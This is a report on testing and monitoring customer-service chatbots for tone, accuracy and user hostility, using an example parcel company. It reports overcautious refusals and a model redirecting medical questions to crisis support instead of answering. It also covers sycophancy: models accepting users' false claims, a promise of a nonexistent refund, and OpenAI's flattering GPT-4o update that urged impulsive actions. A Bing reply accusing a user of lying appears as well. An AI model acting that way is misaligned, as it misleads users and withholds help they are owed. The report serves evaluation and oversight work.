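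Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models for needless refusal in August 2026, using thousands of harmless prompts that look unsafe, and reports that newer models score close to the maximum on the classic collections. Those prompts don't test the effect of swearing separately. The closest recent evidence comes from Guey and colleagues, who found that models almost never refused outright to continue with frustrated users.

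A model can also avoid a question without refusing it. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to medical questions, Llama 8B's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering.

Counting refusals by their opening words can misclassify helpful replies. The list in *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) counts any reply that begins with "I'm sorry" as a refusal. That would include Tern's model answer to a customer asking about a late delivery, "I'm sorry it's late. It reached the local depot this morning", even though it gives the customer everything they asked for.

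### Running a paired test

A company can measure these costs with matched hostile and neutral conversations, like those it uses to test for toxic replies:

1. Choose tasks with answers that someone can check, and include a false claim by the user in some of them.
2. Write a hostile and a neutral version of each task, and make sure that neither asks for a shorter answer or more careful work than the other.
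3. Run each version several times in a fresh conversation, with the settings that customers will get. Add longer conversations if abuse usually builds up over several turns.
4. Score correctness, task completion and agreement with the false claim against a written answer key. Have a different person or model judge score the tone.
5. Compare the two versions of each task, then calculate the average difference and its interval.

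The neutral user in a test should be about as polite as a typical real user. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, classed 81.5% of users as blunt, meaning they gave terse commands with no softening. Only 5.6% were polite and 0.9% were rude. "Where's my parcel?" is therefore a more realistic control than "Could you possibly help me find my parcel?"

Suppose Tern tests two models on 400 tasks, 100 of which contain a false claim. These are invented results:

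| | Model A, neutral user | Model A, hostile user | Model B, neutral user | Model B, hostile user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, from 1 to 10 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Toxic replies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 90% | 81% | 92% | 91% |
| Tasks completed | 88% | 72% | 90% | 89% |
| False claims accepted | 14% | 33% | 6% | 7% |

Model A is politer than model B and would do better on a toxicity test, but it gives hostile users 40 more wrong answers and leaves 68 more of their tasks unfinished.

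The pairs show whether A's drop in accuracy could be due to chance. Suppose A answered 50 tasks correctly only for the neutral user and 14 correctly only for the hostile one. Its accuracy then fell by 36 tasks out of 400, or 9 points, with an interval from 5.2 to 12.8, so hostility almost certainly made A less accurate. If the counts for B were 12 and 8, its accuracy fell by 1 point, with an interval from −1.2 to 3.2, and that drop could easily be due to chance.

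Tern should choose model B and deal with its two toxic replies separately. A classifier might catch an insult before the customer sees it, but it would miss model A's polite promise of a refund that doesn't exist. It therefore makes sense to set a minimum standard for tone and then choose the most accurate model that meets it, because politeness beyond that standard can make a worse answer harder to notice.

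## Monitoring tone after release

Once a chatbot is live, users write things that no tester thought of. The company also keeps changing the product, and a new model version, system prompt or classifier can alter the chatbot's tone. To notice when the tone gets worse, the company has to know what its normal traffic looks like.

### How hostile real traffic is

The best public estimate of how often users mistreat assistants is still about 0.9% of user messages, from Zeng and colleagues' audit of 2023 conversations with 25 models. They calculated this by multiplying the number of flagged messages in each group by the share judged to be genuine mistreatment.

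| What flagged the message | Messages | Share judged genuine | Estimated mistreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | about 11,260 |
| Moderation classifier only | 13,244 | 8.1% | about 1,070 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | about 1,130 |

That makes about 13,460 of nearly 1.5 million messages. Without the correction, the rate would have been 3.0%.

The two detectors agreed on 97% of messages, but mostly because both rarely flagged anything. Their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.12). A company that replaced one detector with the other could therefore see its measured hostility rate jump even if its users' behavior did not change.

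Much of the 0.9% is jailbreaks (attempts to talk the model out of its rules) and pressure to write sexual content, rather than rudeness. Going by the audit's figures for each category, jailbreaks make up about 0.35% of messages and sexual pressure about 0.32%. Swearing, insults and threats on the pattern list make up about 0.13%. Even if everything that only the classifier caught was an insult, rude messages would total about 0.2%, or one in 500.

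The detectors also miss some mistreatment. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither had flagged and found mistreatment in four. If that tiny sample is even roughly representative, mistreatment in the broad sense is several times more common than 0.9%. But all four cases were pressure for role-play or other content, so the estimate for insults may be more accurate.

Hostility also changes over a conversation. Jailbreaks and aggressive demands were most common in the first message. In conversations with at least 12 user messages, the share of messages flagged for swearing, insults or threats rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. Most of the swearing flags were false alarms, so the rise is more informative than the percentages themselves.

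### How many users swear at chatbots

Abusive messages can be a small share of all messages and still come from a large share of users. In November 2026 the company Searchable published an analysis of messages that Americans had sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude over the 12 months to September. It covered 8 million messages that users had shared voluntarily, according to *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (Гайдамашко, 2026). The main result, quoted in NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*, was that 33% of users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot in the past year.

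This is compatible with one abusive message in 500. If a user sends 200 messages a year and each has a 0.2% chance of being abusive, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 33%.

Searchable's other measure, 19.1 derogatory words per 10,000, is harder to reconcile with the audit. If messages averaged 20 words, that would be about one derogatory word in every 26 messages. But a count of swear words includes words from messages that insult no one, such as "Where the hell is my damn parcel?", and a few users could account for most of the total.

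Survey results vary widely with the question asked. Talker Research's *48 of americans think you should speak politely to ai* reports that 7% of 2,000 people described their usual approach to AI as sometimes impolite. In the survey covered by TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, nearly 70% admitted to swearing at chatbots out of frustration. A company should therefore choose one measure and keep using it, because its own trend will be more useful than a comparison with anyone else's figure.

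A rise in user hostility may be an early sign that a model's answers have got worse. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) reports that, in Searchable's study, 52% of hostile messages followed an ignored instruction, a wrong or invented answer, or a misunderstanding. Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture.

Searchable also found that chatbots resolved 24% of complaints containing insults and 35% of those without. NEWStalk 870 concludes that politeness gets results, but the gap could arise even if swearing had no effect. Suppose users bring 1,000 easy problems, of which the chatbot solves 50%, and 1,000 hard ones, of which it solves 10%. If 10% of users with easy problems swear and 30% of those with hard ones do, the chatbot will resolve 20% of complaints with swearing and 32.5% of those without. In controlled experiments, ordinary insults changed accuracy by less than 5 points,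 so harder problems probably explain much of Searchable's 11-point gap. Neither 葉 nor NEWStalk 870 explains how Searchable decided that a complaint was resolved.

### Comparing models on live traffic

The same caution applies to comparisons between chatbots. In the audit of 2023 conversations, the share in which the classifier flagged the user for harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% for Anthropic's Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. This 13-fold difference does not by itself show that FastChat-T5 provoked people.

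Most of the difference between models was already present in users' first messages, before the model had replied. The rate at which the moderation classifier flagged first messages varied 36-fold between models, or 15-fold after the researchers removed repeated openings, while the rate for later messages varied only about 7-fold, so the models differed mainly in which users they attracted. By the estimates in the table, only about 13% of the classifier's flags concerned abuse of the assistant. Much of the spread must therefore reflect how many people came to a model looking for content such as racist jokes.

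To find out which of two versions of its bot makes customers angrier, Tern Parcels should assign customers to the versions at random. If it compares this month's customers with last month's, or the website's with the app's, any difference in anger could come from differences between the groups of customers.

### Apologies and hostility

Zeng and colleagues also examined 721,020 pairs of an assistant's reply and the user's next message. The pattern list flagged 3.16% of the messages that followed an apology and 1.66% of those that followed other replies, so the odds of hostility were 1.94 times as high after an apology. When the researchers controlled for refusals, hedging, reply length and position in the conversation, the ratio fell to 1.56. The ratio exceeded 1 for 20 of the 23 models with enough data.

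Yet models that apologised more received less hostility overall, with a correlation of −0.47 across 24 models. Both patterns can hold at once, as these invented figures show:

| | Replies with an apology | Hostile messages after an apology | Hostile messages after other replies | Hostile messages overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Model B | 5% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

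With each model, users are twice as likely to be hostile after an apology as after other replies. But model A, which apologises four times as often, gets far less hostility overall.

Neither pattern shows what effect apologies have. An assistant usually apologises because something has gone wrong, and the mistake may anger the user whatever the assistant writes next. Some users were also already hostile, and when the researchers accounted for hostility in the user's previous message, the ratio fell to 1.25. In a check of 60 replies, 53 contained a real apology, and 30 of those 53 replies either refused the request or didn't answer it, so users may have been reacting to the missing answer.

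The comparison between models is also confounded, because models that apologise a lot tend to be better trained. They probably attract calmer users and frustrate them less.

To find out whether apologies provoke users, a company would have to remove the apologies at random from otherwise identical replies and compare what users write next. Until a company does this, it is reasonable to follow the researchers' advice, which is to treat an apology without a solution as a sign that the answer needs work and to avoid apologising again. Tern's rule of apologising once and then giving the delivery time already fits this advice.

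### Bad replies that filters miss

Besides user hostility, a company has to monitor its own chatbot for bad replies, and a filter will find only some of them. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and collected 68 in which a chatbot's published conversation had embarrassed or harmed the company behind it. It paired each conversation with a corrected version containing a good reply, then tested ten moderation systems and three general-purpose language models on both sets. The table shows some of the results.

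| System | Failures flagged, of 68 | Corrected versions flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 8 | 0 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given a list of hazards | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, given a list of hazards | 61 | 5 |

(The paper reports lower false-positive rates for some systems, such as 40% for LLM Guard, because it divides false alarms by the number of flags. Dividing by the 68 corrected conversations gives 51%.)

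For simpler filters that can't read a whole conversation, the test also counted a flag on the user's message as catching the failure. Even with this lenient scoring, Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint missed nearly nine in ten failures.

Some of these misses were inevitable, because more than a third of the incidents involved false information, which a toxicity filter isn't built to detect. Others violated only the company's own standards. In one RealHarm transcript, an Air India assistant wrote a "salty poem" about the airline's delays and lost luggage when a customer asked for one. In another, an AT&T bot kept asking a customer to repeat a request for a human representative. Neither bot's replies were toxic, but the AT&T exchange could anger even a calm customer.

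In one transcript, a user asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot whether it was happy with the conversation. The chatbot accused the user of lying and wrote, "You have wasted my time and resources, and you have disrespected me". This reply is hostile, but a word-based filter would miss it because it contains no swear words or slurs.

The language models did much better, partly because they read the whole conversation and had a description of each hazard. Their scores may be slightly inflated, since the incidents were public and some were famous enough to appear in their training data. The collection is also small and excludes failures that stayed private. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against using it as a quantitative benchmark, but it's still good evidence that a company will miss many of its worst conversations if it reviews only the ones its filter flags.

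### A monitoring procedure

A workable routine has five parts:

1. Sample conversations every week. Draw some at random from all traffic and some from places where trouble is likely, such as flagged chats, complaints and long conversations.
2. Run a fixed set of test conversations on every update, including changes to the system prompt. The set should contain hostile and neutral versions of the same tasks, and some false claims by the user. If another company supplies the model, run it on a schedule too.
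3. Track the rate of bad replies separately for each language and for short and long conversations.
4. Have people read the sampled chats from beginning to end, without knowing which version of the bot wrote them. They should record whom any rudeness was aimed at and whether the user got an answer.
5. Before each release, write down what result will trigger a return to the previous version and who can order it.

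Random sampling can find rude replies that the filter misses. Suppose Tern's bot has 30,000 conversations a month and the filter flags 600. Reviewers read 200 of the flagged chats and find a rude reply in 60, which suggests about 180 among all 600. They also read 500 randomly chosen unflagged chats and find a rude reply in two, which suggests about 118 more among the other 29,400. By these estimates, the filter misses about 40% of the rude conversations. The estimate for the unflagged chats is very rough, since two cases in 500 are compatible with a total of about 30 to 425, but reviewers would have found none of these cases by reading only flagged chats.

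Separate rates for each chat length and language are useful because the mix of conversations changes. If 0.2% of short chats and 2% of long ones contain a rude reply, and long chats grow from 10% to 30% of the total, the overall rate rises from 0.38% to 0.74% even though the bot is no ruder in chats of either length. An overall rate can also hide frequent rude replies in a language that few customers use.

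For the rollback rule, Tern can send a random half of its customers to the new version and compare the share of conversations with a rude reply:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates for the old and new versions, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of conversations, and p is the rate for both versions together. A z above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. If 20 of 5,000 conversations with the old version and 40 of 5,000 with the new one contain a rude reply, z is 2.6 and Tern should go back. The same rates in 500 conversations each give 0.8, which proves nothing. If Tern repeats the comparison every day, it will sometimes exceed 2 by luck, so it should either fix the date of the comparison in advance or demand a higher value.

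When insults are rare, it makes sense to pause the release after a single confirmed insult to a civil customer, without waiting for a statistically significant difference. If the new version insulted a user in one conversation in 1,000, Tern would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one insult. With 500 customers a day on the new version, that would take six days.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

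In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, even though it had test sets, expert reviewers and a trial with real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. A toxicity monitor would probably have shown nothing unusual, because the replies were pleasant.

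The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

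| Check before release | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets | Generally good | None of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was "slightly off" | OpenAI gave more weight to the figures |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | People often like replies that agree with them |

The trial with users failed because it measured approval, and the new version's fault was sycophancy, so a worse model could get a better result. Running the trial for longer or with more people might only have made OpenAI more confident in the misleading result.

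The testers' unease was vague, but it was the only signal that correctly indicated a problem. Some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy itself. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company that rents its model should check that its supplier will keep the old version available, because otherwise it may be unable to switch back.

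OpenAI now says that it will block a release over problems of personality or behaviour even when the measurements look good, and that it will add tests for sycophancy. The account is credible because it is unflattering to the company, but it includes no test scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was or how much the new reward contributed. For a company like Tern, the easiest protection is probably to check how often each new version agrees with the false claims in the fixed test set. A version that agrees with twice as many as the previous one shouldn't be released, even if customers like it.

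### ChatGPT's swearing in August 2026

The other shift is much harder to assess. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, published on 20 August 2026, describes ChatGPT swearing in a casual chat about the television series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. It used the f-word to describe how awful a character's actions were, although the writer had typed nothing stronger than "God damn". Colleagues had noticed similar swearing, and a search turned up two Reddit threads about it. The writer thinks he has found the reason, but nobody has confirmed a cause.

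This shows that some users met unexpected swearing, but not that ChatGPT swore more than before, because people who notice something odd look for others who have noticed it and usually find some. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT broke a rule. OpenAI has treated avoiding profanity as a default that context can override, and "God damn" is arguably such context. The swearing was also aimed at a fictional character, not at the user.

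OpenAI could settle the matter from its own logs, because the likely explanations predict different patterns:

| Possible explanation | What the logs should show |
|---|---|
| A new model version or system prompt | A jump on the date of the change, even in new chats with users who don't swear |
| Closer matching of the user's language | A rise mainly after users swear mildly |
| Memory of earlier chats | A rise mainly among users who swore in the past, which disappears when memory is off |
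| More attention to an old habit | No change in the rate |

Running a fixed test set would distinguish the first explanation from the others within an hour, if the set includes casual chats. A set of only complaints and insults could miss swearing that appears in friendly conversations.

There is some evidence that newer models swear more in their reasoning, the text they write to themselves while working on a task. Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026) searched the reasoning of 102 models in 200,353 test runs. Only 14 models swore, and the six that used the f-word all came out in mid-July 2026 or later. None of the 14 was an OpenAI GPT model, so these results don't explain what ChatGPT users saw.

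Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) found the f-word in 50 of 2,655 runs by one language model, mostly long runs that ended in failure. Two runs accounted for 241 of the 316 uses. A company that tracked only the total number of swear words would have seen an alarming spike, and would have needed counts for each conversation to see that two bad ones caused most of it.
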